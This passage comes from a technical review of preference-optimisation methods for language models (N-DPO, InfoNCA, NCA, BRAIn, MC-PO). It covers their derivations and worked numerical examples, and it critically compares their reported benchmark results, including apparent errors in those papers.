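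SimPO relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model from drifting away from the reference model. Meng and colleagues concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. N-SimPO constrains the model to the reference again, but only in the total probability of the two completions. This requires the reference model's probabilities, which SimPO does not use, although developers can compute them in advance.

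### How the penalty acts during training

Let P be the pair's length-normalised total and ℓ the average log-probability per token of a completion. The gradient of the penalty is

∇R = 2λ log(P_θ/P_ref) · [ (π̄_θ(y_w|x)/P_θ) ∇ℓ_w + (π̄_θ(y_l|x)/P_θ) ∇ℓ_l ]

Suppose the reference model's geometric means are 0.50 for the preferred completion and 0.40 for the rejected one, and those of the model being trained have fallen to 0.45 and 0.25. The gap is wider, so the pairwise loss is lower. The total has dropped from 0.90 to 0.70, and log(0.70/0.90) is −0.251. With λ = 0.1, the penalty pushes up the preferred completion's average log-probability with a weight of 0.032 and the rejected one's with a weight of 0.018.

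With β = 1, the pairwise loss in N-DPO raises the probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.410. The penalty is smaller, but it is the only term that resists a fall in both probabilities, and it matters more as the pairwise gradient shrinks. If the total probability has risen above the reference level, the penalty lowers both.

Im and colleagues conclude that the penalty acts mainly through low-probability tokens. Their derivation writes each token's contribution as ∇π/π. Because ∇π also shrinks with π, dividing by π does not give a token with probability 0.01 ninety times the influence of one with probability 0.9. In a softmax, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − π, which is 0.99 for the unlikely token and 0.1 for the likely one. For a token with probability 0.0001, the derivative is 0.9999,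 hardly more than for the token at 0.01.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sums the absolute gradient over the scores of all tokens and obtains the same factor, as 2(1 − π). *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradient over all of a model's parameters during reinforcement learning and found it roughly proportional to 1 − π. Unlikely tokens therefore dominate the penalty's gradient only relative to tokens that the model is almost sure of, and their influence is bounded. The factor also appears in DPO's own gradient, so it isn't specific to the penalty. Between two whole completions, however, the more probable one receives the larger push.

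### An earlier constraint on the pair

The idea of restraining the pair's total predates N-DPO. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, the first version of the C2-DPO paper, proposed two penalties. One squares the change in log(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which is the N-DPO penalty without length normalisation. The other squares the sum of the two log-ratios, so it is zero when the preferred completion's log-probability rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. They prove that if either penalty is zero and the gap reaches its target, the preferred completion must become more probable and the rejected one less probable.

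They tested both on a 7-billion-parameter model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging answers to 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The penalty on the log-ratios did better against DPO than the penalty on the total. They used the same λ for both without tuning it, so the comparison is rough. Still, the penalty on the total has a weakness with long answers. When the total is fixed, the preferred completion can gain at most the probability that the rejected one had, which is almost zero for a text of a few hundred tokens. Length normalisation removes this limit in practice, as the 40-million-fold increase above illustrates.

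### Should the total stay constant?

Im and colleagues give different reasons in two abstracts for keeping the total probability of the compared completions constant. In the abstract on Apple's website, they start from the fact that a transformer's probabilities sum to one, and attribute over-optimisation partly to a mismatch between the partition functions of the trained model and the ideal model. In the conference abstract, they don't mention the partition function and refer only to a fall in the total likelihood of the responses in the dataset.

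Only the second reason describes something that can happen. The implicit reward's partition function equals one throughout training, even without a penalty. Part of the first reason still holds if we treat the pair as a sample. The partition function is the average of π_θ/π_ref over all completions, weighted by π_ref. Over just the two compared completions, the same average is their total probability under π_θ divided by their total under π_ref, which can be any positive number. The penalty pulls this average towards one, the value of the full average.

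However, an average over two completions need not equal the average over all of them, even in the ideal model. Ideal training multiplies the pair's total probability by the pair's average of exp(r/β), weighted by π_ref, and divides it by Z(x). The total stays constant only if the pair's average equals Z(x), the reference model's average over all completions. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which completions A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each completion counts as one token, so length normalisation has no effect.

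| Compared pair | Total under the reference model | Total under the ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| A and B | 0.800 | 0.471 |
| B and C | 0.500 | 0.821 |
| A and C, if B's reward is 4 | 0.700 | 0.108 |

A constant total is almost exactly right for A and C, but it is much too high for A and B, because the ideal model moves probability to C, which that pair does not include. In the last row, B is far better than both compared completions, and the ideal model answers with B 89% of the time. If training produces the correct ratio of C to A but holds their total at 0.700, the model's average reward minus the KL penalty is 1.93, compared with 1.60 for the reference model and an attainable score of 2.91.

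DPO's loss does not determine the pair's total probability, so the penalty supplies a default of no change. This is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the other completions, but a worse one when β is small, because rare completions with very high rewards then make up most of Z(x) and nearly every ordinary pair should lose probability to them. Asadi and colleagues observed something similar. Their method was meant to prevent the pair's probability from collapsing, but they report that the best models had usually raised the probability of some answers outside the training data.

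### Two rivals that support the preferred completion directly

Im and colleagues compare their penalty with two methods that act only on the preferred completion. DPO+SFT adds the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. The added term always pushes up the probability of the preferred completion, even if it is already above the reference level.

DPOP, or DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to DPO's loss only when the preferred completion is less probable under the trained model than under the reference model. It does this by subtracting a multiple of max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)) inside DPO's logistic function. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the method to the observation that DPO can lose accuracy when the two completions differ by only a few edits. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the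 name DPOP for a different method, which penalises the reference model's most likely answer whenever the trained model ranks the pair wrongly.

Meng and colleagues provide independent evidence on imitation terms. They tested nine methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training. It scored between 64.6% and 67.4% after training with the four methods that have an imitation term, and between 43.9% and 58.2% with the other five, which include DPO and SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the four methods with an imitation term did worse. Their length-controlled win rates were 26.9% to 31.3%, slightly above the 26.0% measured before preference training, while the other five reached 33.1% to 44.7%. The methods differ in other respects too, but the results suggest that an imitation term preserves existing abilities partly by limiting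 how much the model learns from the preferences.

### Results on three models

Im and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-controlled win rate (LC) on AlpacaEval 2. It also shows how many points the average score on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense changed after this training.

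| Method | Mistral LC | Mistral tests | Llama LC | Llama tests | OLMo LC | OLMo tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.17 | | 18.84 | | 4.50 | |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 | −3.27 | 26.74 | +1.14 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05 | −3.41 | 25.54 | +3.69 | 8.70 | −4.81 |
| DPO+SFT | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
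| DPOP | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

N-DPO is ahead of DPO in all six comparisons. Its leads in raw win rate are 2.0, 3.4 and 3.7 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.4 points. None of these leads is convincing alone, except perhaps the one for OLMo, but three in the same direction are more persuasive. N-DPO also had more chances to do well, because the listed settings allow 45 combinations for N-DPO and nine for DPO. Im and colleagues chose among settings by win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, which uses the same prompts as the second. On that first version, N-DPO was slightly behind DPO for Mistral and Llama.

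The penalty was less useful for SimPO. The length-controlled rate fell slightly on Mistral and by 1.2 points on Llama, although Llama's test average improved. On OLMo, N-SimPO raised the length-controlled rate from 5.15% to 8.70% but lost 4.81 points on the tests, compared with 0.73 for SimPO. Its score on the easier half of ARC, a science quiz, fell by 14 points. Im and colleagues explain that SimPO worked best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate, margin and β, so it barely changed the model, whereas the penalty made larger updates worthwhile. That would make the comparison with SimPO's small loss unfair, but N-SimPO also did worse than plain DPO on both measures in the table.

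The abstract claims relative improvements of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks for Llama. The benchmark claim is correct, since the test average was 9.7% higher after N-DPO (71.24) than after DPO (64.95). The AlpacaEval 2 claim does not match the results, which show a relative gain of 15% (from 21.72% to 24.97%), or 14% using raw win rates (from 24.18% to 27.57%). The paper also describes N-SimPO's gain in raw win rate on OLMo as over 75%, but the reported increase from 3.66% to 10.02% is a gain of 174%. The text may describe an earlier set of runs.

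The improvements over the untrained models on the general tests also call for some caution. Im and colleagues measured Mistral-7B-Instruct at 44.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, while Meng and colleagues measured 60.4% with five worked examples in the prompt. A score so far below the model's usual level suggests that the question format lowered it. Llama gained 8.5 points on MMLU after N-SimPO training, but preferences between chat answers are unlikely to have taught it that many facts, and it probably became better at answering in the expected form.

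The DPO+SFT result for Llama looks unreliable as well. Its win rate of 4.12% is far below the untrained model's 18.84%, which would be a surprising effect of imitating good answers. Im and colleagues also report two different scores for this method on the first AlpacaEval: 76.43% in the main results and 93.52%, the highest Llama score in the study, in an appendix. They may have evaluated a poor run, so the comparison is weak evidence that the penalty beats an imitation term.

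### How much the penalty contributes

To separate the effects of the two changes in N-DPO, Im and colleagues also trained length-normalised DPO without the penalty (λ = 0). The table compares length-controlled win rates from this ablation with those from the main results.

| Model | DPO, main results | λ = 0, ablation | N-DPO, ablation | N-DPO, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 23.66 | 20.21 | 22.10 | 25.48 |
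| Llama | 21.72 | 28.50 | 29.41 | 24.97 |
| OLMo | 8.96 | 7.34 | 8.02 | 9.88 |

In the ablation, the penalty improves each model only slightly, by 1.9, 0.9 and 0.7 points. For Llama, length normalisation without the penalty scores 6.8 points higher than DPO and also beats the N-DPO model from the main results.

The two N-DPO columns seem to describe the same settings, since their scores on the first AlpacaEval are identical for all three models, yet their AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by up to 4.4 points. The cause, perhaps a new sample of answers or a change in the evaluation, had a larger effect than the penalty. If the ablation's N-DPO scores are correct, N-DPO scores below DPO on Mistral and OLMo. The evidence for the penalty therefore rests mainly on the comparison within the ablation, where the gains are consistent but small.

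### Accuracy of the implicit reward

An implicit reward can also serve as a reward model for new text. Im and colleagues measured how often it ranked the preferred completion above the rejected one on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on two datasets not used in training, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, N-DPO reached 77.2% for Llama, compared with 74.7% for DPO, and 73.3% for OLMo, compared with 71.1%. With these models, N-DPO also did better than DPO in three of the four comparisons on the other two datasets. The largest gain was for Llama on HelpSteer2, from 68.2% to 75.0%, and the one decline was 0.8 points on HH-RLHF.

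The figures for Mistral look like an error. N-DPO is listed at 94.28% on UltraFeedback, 81.94% on HH-RLHF and 56.33% on HelpSteer2, whereas DPO has 80.73%, 55.12% and 66.15%. The 94.28% is exactly N-DPO's score on the first AlpacaEval, so someone seems to have copied that score into the row and pushed the accuracies one column to the right. The true values would then be 81.94% on UltraFeedback and 56.33% on HH-RLHF, with the HelpSteer2 result missing. Both would be about one point above DPO, in line with the other models.

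Two other details support this reading. Every other HelpSteer2 accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs out of 384, but 56.33% does not. And when Im and colleagues varied λ between 0.025 and 0.1, Mistral's reward accuracy stayed between 83.3% and 84.6%, well below 94%. This experiment also shows that N-DPO's accuracy depends little on the exact strength of the penalty within this range. Neither Apple's page nor the conference listing carries a correction.

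### A few tokens account for most of the fall

A large fall in a completion's probability could come from small changes at every token or from large changes at a few. To see which, Im and colleagues compared each token's log-probability before and after training. They classed a token as an outlier if its log-probability fell by at least 2 and the fall was among roughly the largest 5%.

After DPO on Mistral, outliers made up 4.9% of 58,655 tokens and had fallen by an average of 4.1, while all tokens together had fallen by an average of 0.30. The outliers therefore account for about 68% of the net fall. On OLMo, they made up only 1.8% of the tokens but also account for about 68% of the net fall. The most frequent outliers were full stops, line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". Most other tokens hardly changed, which may explain how a model can make the preferred completions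 much less probable and still write better answers.

Im and colleagues state that the penalty reduces displacement both overall and in the outliers, but their token figures support this only for SimPO. On Mistral, the average change per token was −0.93 with SimPO and −0.81 with N-SimPO, but it worsened from −0.30 with DPO to −0.48 with N-DPO. The average outlier on Mistral also fell further after N-DPO (6.0) than after DPO (4.1). On OLMo, N-DPO made the outliers less extreme (−4.5, compared with −5.9 for DPO) but more than doubled the average fall, from 0.16 to 0.38. One possible reason is that the best N-DPO runs used a learning rate about three times as high as DPO's, which moved the models further.

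A fall in probability concentrated on a few tokens can still be harmful. Changing punctuation rarely matters, but in 2 + 2 = 4 the last token determines whether the answer is right. Meng and colleagues use this example, from earlier work, to offer a possible explanation for the losses on GSM8K.

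## Normalising over a set of candidate completions

Holding a pair's total probability steady relies on a guess about completions outside the pair. Datasets such as UltraFeedback have four scored completions for each prompt, but DPO uses only the order of two of them. Several methods instead use the whole candidate set. They convert the scores into shares that sum to one within the set, and so replace the partition function with a short sum over known completions.

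### InfoNCA

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* introduced two such losses in 2024, InfoNCA and NCA. InfoNCA comes from a guessing task. Suppose that a set of K completions contains one draw from the ideal model and K − 1 draws from the reference model, in random order. How likely is it that completion i is the one from the ideal model? The probability of drawing the set in that way is

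π*(y_i|x) × (product of π_ref(y_j|x) over the other completions)

This equals π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times the product of all K reference probabilities, which is the same for every i. The ratio is exp(r_i/α)/Z(x), where α is the temperature applied to the scores, and Z(x) is also the same for every i. Both common factors cancel, and the answer is a softmax of the scores:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

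The model under training gives its own answer to the same question through its implicit rewards r̂_i, which are β times the log-ratios:

q_i = exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j)

InfoNCA uses a cross-entropy loss, −Σ_i p_i log q_i, to train the second set of shares to match the first. The table shows this calculation for four completions with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and α = 1.

| Score | exp(score) | Target share p | Model's share at the start | First push on the implicit reward |
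|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.250 | +0.394 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.250 | −0.013 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.250 | −0.163 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.250 | −0.218 |

The push on each implicit reward is p_i − q_i. The second-best completion starts with a slight downward push because the best one takes most of the target. The loss starts at log 4 = 1.386 and can fall to 0.948, the entropy of the target shares. (The paper puts the minimum at zero, which is correct only for the KL divergence between the two sets of shares.)

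At the minimum, r̂_i = r_i/α + C(x) for some constant C(x). Dividing by β gives log-ratios of r_i/(αβ) plus a constant, so the solution is the ideal model at temperature αβ.

With two candidates, the target share of the better one is σ((r_w − r_l)/α). The InfoNCA loss is DPO's loss averaged over labellers who choose the better completion with that probability. As α approaches zero, the share approaches one and the loss becomes −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l), which is DPO's loss.

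### A shift common to all candidates

Like DPO, InfoNCA constrains only the differences between implicit rewards, not their absolute level. Adding the same amount to all four implicit rewards multiplies every exp(r̂_i) by the same factor, which cancels in q_i. Implicit rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same minimum loss, 0.948, as −5, −6, −7 and −8. With β = 1, the second set makes even the best completion about 148 times less probable than it was under the reference model. Using four candidates instead of a pair determines three reward differences instead of one, but the loss still doesn't constrain the candidates' total probability.

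Yet both this paper and *BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) prove that the ideal model is the only solution. The proofs assume that candidate sets are drawn at random from a distribution covering every possible completion. Different sets then overlap and link every completion to every other, as the chain of comparisons did for DPO in the example with A, B and C. In practice, training uses only a handful of long texts for each prompt, and two such sets almost never share a completion. The theorems therefore do not rule out likelihood displacement in practice, and with InfoNCA the likelihood of the preferred completions did fall during training, as it did with DPO.

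### Candidates from a different model

BRAIn derives nearly the same loss from distribution matching, an older line of work. The ideal model is an energy-based model, defined by unnormalised weights and their partition function. Distribution matching trains a language model to approximate it by drawing completions from another model μ and reweighting them.

In BRAIn, μ is a recent copy of the model under training. It generates 32 completions for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Pandey and colleagues then compute two weights for each completion:

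a_i ∝ exp(r_i/α) · π_ref(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x)

b_i ∝ π_θ(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x)

The method divides each kind of weight by its sum over the 32 completions, which is known as self-normalised importance sampling. The division cancels Z(x), which would otherwise appear in every a_i. The push on log π_θ(y_i|x) is a_i − b_i. If μ is the reference model, a_i is InfoNCA's target share and b_i is the model's share with β = 1, so the two methods are the same. If μ generates a completion four times as often as the reference model does, both of that completion's weights are divided by four before normalisation to correct for the oversampling.

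InfoNCA on UltraFeedback makes no such correction, and could not, because some of the candidates come from GPT-4, whose probabilities for a given text are not public. Leaving out the correction does not change the exact solution, because μ appears in both a_i and b_i and cancels when they are equal. When the model cannot fit every set, the correction affects only which errors count most. BRAIn's own correction is approximate. A ratio of probabilities over hundreds of tokens can be extremely large or small, so Pandey and colleagues average the log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

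Subtracting b_i is essential. Without it, every weight is positive and the model learns to imitate all 32 completions, including the bad ones. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the share of answers that the training reward model scored above the dataset's own answers fell from 95.4% to 58.3% without the subtraction. Subtracting b_i without dividing by its sum gave only 59.1%. The division makes the 32 weights sum to zero, so only differences between candidates matter. This reduces noise in the gradient but also makes the loss insensitive to a common shift.

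### What the additional candidates contribute

Pandey and colleagues changed DPO into BRAIn one step at a time, using the same data throughout, to separate the effect of using scores from the effect of comparing more completions. All four versions use 32 sampled completions per prompt. The table shows win rates against the dataset's answers, with Mixtral-8x7B as an independent judge.

| Version | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, independent judge |
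|---|---|---|
| DPO on 16 sampled pairs | 87.4 | 66.7 |
| Soft labels in place of hard ones | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| One softmax over all 32 completions | 93.3 | 73.9 |
| New samples during training (BRAIn) | 95.4 | 74.4 |

Comparing all 32 completions together contributed most, adding 4.6 points with the independent judge. The confidence intervals are about ±1.2 points, so the gain from soft labels is probably real too, but the gain from the last step is too small to distinguish from noise. In a separate test, BRAIn improved as the number of completions rose to eight, then levelled off.

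With this judge, BRAIn had a win rate of 74.4% on the Anthropic data and 64.7% on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 67.0% and 60.3% for ordinary DPO, which was trained on the human-labelled pairs. GPT-4 also compared the two methods directly on 500 examples from each dataset. It preferred BRAIn in 44.0% of the dialogues and DPO in 21.4%, a clear lead. For the summaries, it preferred BRAIn in 42.1% and DPO in 38.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues do not report whether the preferred completions became less probable.

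The results for InfoNCA are less decisive. The researchers trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. For DPO, they paired the best completion in each set of four with a random other one. They also tried two ways of using all four completions with DPO. The table includes NCA, the second of the two losses. MT-bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, and the AlpacaEval results are from the first version of that benchmark.

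| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

With 805 prompts and win rates near 91%, the standard error on AlpacaEval is about one point, so these differences could all be noise. The human raters liked DPO with three pairs about as much as InfoNCA, which suggests the three additional completions mattered more than the softmax. The researchers argue that combinations of pairs lack InfoNCA's guarantee of reaching the ideal model, but the earlier argument about chains of comparisons also applies to pairs if the labels reflect the size of the reward differences.

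The scores themselves probably also contributed little. The default α in these runs was 0.01. On a ten-point scale, a completion that leads another by half a point therefore gets e^50 times its weight. Even if the scores were first divided by ten, the factor would be 148. The target is close to a hard label for the best of the four completions, and the other three scores have almost no influence unless there is a near tie. In the paper's own tests over a range of settings, performance was less sensitive to α than to β.

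A later experiment supports this reading. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-8B model with one preferred completion and one, two or three randomly chosen rejected ones in a single softmax, which amounts to InfoNCA with hard labels. With one, two and three rejected completions, the win rates were 33.7%, 33.7% and 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and 60.3%, 61.5% and 61.2% on Arena-Hard. Adding candidates barely improved the average, but it made training more consistent, as the standard deviation across three random seeds fell from 2.5 points to 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2. BRAIn's larger gain could come from its softer labels or from its use of up to 32 completions from the model itself.

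### NCA

NCA removes the blind spot by changing the guessing task. This time there is only one completion, which came with equal probability from the ideal model or the reference model. The probability that it came from the ideal model is

π*(y|x) / (π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = σ(r/α − log Z(x))

There are no other candidates for Z(x) to cancel against, so it stays. The model's estimate of the same probability is σ(r̂), and training should therefore bring r̂ to r/α − log Z(x). Z(x) is unknown, and NCA replaces it with the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K candidates. The loss becomes

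L_NCA = −Σ_i [ p_i log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i) ]

The first term raises the implicit reward of completion i in proportion to its target share, and the second lowers every implicit reward with the same weight. Differentiating the bracket with respect to r̂_i and setting the result to zero gives

p_i σ(−r̂_i) = (1/K) σ(r̂_i)

Since σ(r̂)/σ(−r̂) = exp(r̂), the solution is exp(r̂_i) = K p_i, or

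r̂_i = log(K p_i) = r_i/α − log[ (1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/α) ]

So each completion has its own target, the scaled reward minus the logarithm of a sample estimate of the partition function. A completion should gain probability if its share of the set is more than 1/K. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the targets are 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054. The NCA loss is minimised only at these values, while the InfoNCA loss is also minimised if the same constant is added to all of them. One line of the paper's derivation estimates Z(x) by the sum over the candidates without dividing by K, but the loss above matches the average. With the sum, every target would be log p_i, which is never positive, so even the best completion would have to become less probable.

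For a pair with a hard label, K = 2 and p_w = 1, so the preferred completion's target is log 2, about 0.69. The rejected completion has no lower limit. DPO sets no target for either completion and no limit on the gap between them.

When all implicit rewards are zero, NCA's push on completion i is half of p_i − 1/K, which is exactly half of InfoNCA's, so NCA's first step moves the model in the same direction. Their effects differ later in training. Suppose that DPO-style training has lowered the preferred completion's implicit reward to −1 and the rejected one's to −6. DPO now pushes them apart with a weight of σ(−5) = 0.007, too little to reverse the fall. NCA pushes the preferred completion up with a weight of σ(1) − ½σ(−1) = 0.597, however low the rejected one's reward is. An early fall of the kind that Razin and colleagues describe is therefore still possible with NCA, but the upward push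 on the preferred completion strengthens as its reward falls.

### How good the estimate has to be

NCA's targets are only as accurate as its estimate of Z(x). In the example with completions A, B and C (rewards of 0, 1 and 2, α = β = 1), suppose that the candidate set is A and B. Their average exp(r) is 1.859, and NCA uses its logarithm, 0.620, in place of the true prompt constant of 1.027. B's target is then 0.380, although the correct value is slightly negative, at −0.027. A's target is −0.620 instead of −1.027. Both targets are 0.407 too high because the set does not contain C. The paper presents it as a guarantee that the better completion in a pair always has a target of at least zero under NCA. This guarantee is relative to the candidates, and the best completion in a mediocre set can still have a negative target under the ideal model, as B does here.

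The source of the candidates also matters more than for InfoNCA. The average estimates Z(x) only if the candidates come from the reference model. If they come from stronger models, as many UltraFeedback completions do, the average is too high and the targets are too low. A completion much better than the reference model's usual output could then have a negative target because three others in its set are even better.

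A further mismatch comes from β. The derivation assumes that the implicit reward is the plain log-ratio (β = 1), but the experiments used β = 0.01 on UltraFeedback and 0.1 on a reasoning dataset. The target for the log-ratio is then (r/α − log Z(x))/β, and the resulting probabilities no longer sum to one. In the example with β = 0.1, completion C would need a probability of more than 3,000. InfoNCA avoids this because its free constant can adjust to any β. With β = 0.1, a target of log 2 means that a completion must become 1,024 times as probable. A single long text can easily do so, and the conflict arises only across all completions together. NCA as used in practice therefore gives the preferred completion a definite positive target, but not the one the ideal model implies.

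### NCA's record against DPO

The main test of NCA used UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers trained two Mistral models with each method at β = 0.1 and tested them on eight benchmarks. The likelihood of the preferred completions fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 24.5% before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. Nearly all of NCA's lead comes from three sets of school mathematics problems. On SVAMP, for instance, NCA scored 65.3% and DPO 34.1%. On HumanEval, a coding test, DPO scored higher, with 31.7% to NCA's 26.8%. For the larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, the average was 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. DPO lowered its HumanEval score from 61.0% to 47.6%, whereas NCA raised it to 62.8%. NCA improved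 Mixtral's average by only 1.6 points, so its lead over DPO on this model comes mainly from avoiding the decline that DPO caused.

The researchers suggest that NCA suits tasks where the preferred completion is a correct solution worth staying close to, and that DPO may suit general chat better. The paper's sample answers are consistent with this, as those from the NCA model resemble the dataset's preferred completions more closely. However, a weakness of the experiment is that it uses the same fixed β for both losses. β has a different effect in each, since DPO has no finite target for a hard pair, so this setting could favour either method.

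Chen and colleagues later tested chat independently, training three models with eleven offline methods and trying seven learning rates for each. NCA scored below DPO in all six comparisons, and other losses that judge each completion separately also mostly scored below DPO. Similarly, the imitation terms that Meng and colleagues tested preserved mathematical ability but reduced the improvement in chat. Keeping the preferred completion's probability from falling seems to help where its content has to be right, but elsewhere it seems to make the model learn somewhat less from the preferences.

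An experiment in the NCA paper shows how much both losses depend on the reference model. When the implicit reward was β log π_θ instead of β times the log-ratio, the MT-bench score dropped from 7.63 to 4.65 for InfoNCA and from 7.52 to 5.82 for NCA, and the models' KL divergence from their starting point was about eight to nine times as large. Adding an imitation term recovered most of the lost score. SimPO's success without a reference model therefore does not automatically carry over to these losses.

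### Rejected completions as samples of the constant

Chen and colleagues treat preference training as maximum likelihood, which gives the rejected completions a different role. They define a probability model

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) / Z_θ(x)

where μ is the distribution that supplies candidates, and fit it to preferred completions as if these were draws from the ideal model. The loss on one preferred completion is −r̂(x,y_w) + log Z_θ(x). To estimate Z_θ(x), they average exp(r̂) over the preferred completion and M rejected ones. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

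−r̂(x,y_w) + log[ exp(r̂(x,y_w)) + Σ_i exp(r̂(x,y_i)) ]

Normalising over a candidate set with only one rejected completion gives DPO. A rejected completion can be seen as a sample for estimating a normalising constant, so sampling theory can guide the choice of rejected completion.

The normalising constant Z_θ(x) differs from the partition function Z(x) in that it contains the implicit rewards of the model being trained instead of the true rewards. If μ is the reference model and β = 1, Z_θ(x) equals one throughout training, as the implicit reward's partition function always does. The constant then doesn't need to be estimated, and the exact loss reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions. The rejected completions affect the exact loss only when β differs from one or the candidates don't come from the reference model.

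With a different β, the fit is also not quite the intended one. p_θ approaches the ideal model, but it multiplies the log-ratio of π_θ by β. If μ is the reference model, the differences between the language model's own log-ratios are therefore 1/β times the ideal ones, or a hundred times too large at β = 0.01, the value used in these experiments. The likelihood argument is thus better seen as a motivation for a sampling rule than as a proof that the rule leads to the ideal model.

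### Choosing hard negatives

The rule follows from the gradient of log Z_θ(x), which is the average of ∇r̂(x,y) over completions drawn from p_θ. The completions that matter most to this average are those that the current model favours, and a candidate with a very low implicit reward contributes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore select rejected completions that the model still ranks highly, known as hard negatives. Their method, MC-PO, does so with a Monte Carlo kernel, a procedure that takes a set of candidates and returns one at random:

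1. Take the candidate completions of the prompt.
2. Compute exp(r̂) for each under the current model and divide by the total.
3. Draw one candidate with these probabilities and use it as the rejected completion.

The probability of drawing each candidate changes as the model trains. At the start, all implicit rewards are zero, so the rejected completion is drawn uniformly at random. Suppose that later in training five candidates have log-ratios of −10, −30, −50, −70 and −90. With β = 0.01, their probabilities are 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.13, so the kernel favours the hardest one only mildly. Two variants, one that always took the highest-weight candidate and one that always took the lowest, did no better than the random draw. The lowest-weight variant performed poorly, and its results varied a good deal between runs.

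MC-PO departs from the theory by counting exp(r̂) twice. The loss above weights each rejected completion by this factor, which is correct for candidates drawn from μ, but the kernel is already more likely to select candidates with a high exp(r̂). MC-PO is therefore a heuristic that concentrates on hard negatives more than an exact estimate of the gradient would.

For most of the experiments, Chen and colleagues used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked completions per prompt. They took the best as preferred, discarded the second and drew the rejected one from the remaining five. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used the model itself to generate six completions per UltraFeedback prompt. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers, as judged by Mistral Large. Each is an average over three seeds, followed by the standard deviation. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are not length-controlled.

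| Model and benchmark | DPO | NCA | MC-PO | Online MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 17.3 ± 0.4 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 39.9 ± 0.8 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 20.5 ± 0.4 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 39.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 0.6 |
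| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 72.4 ± 0.2 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.9 |

MC-PO beats DPO in every row of the results table. Its largest leads, on Mistral-7B, are the least certain because DPO's results varied so much between seeds. (The paper's text gives these leads as 4.5 and 9 points, but its table gives 5.8 and 10.7.) For the other two models, the leads are 0.8 to 3.5 points. The advantage grew with more negatives. With three rejected completions, MC-PO reached 37.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 66.2% on Arena-Hard for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 34.4% and 61.2% when the three were chosen at random. This is better evidence for choosing candidates than for just adding more. MC-PO takes about 30% longer to train than DPO. Training DPO on an expanded set of pairs took four times as long and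 reached only 34.2% and 59.6%.

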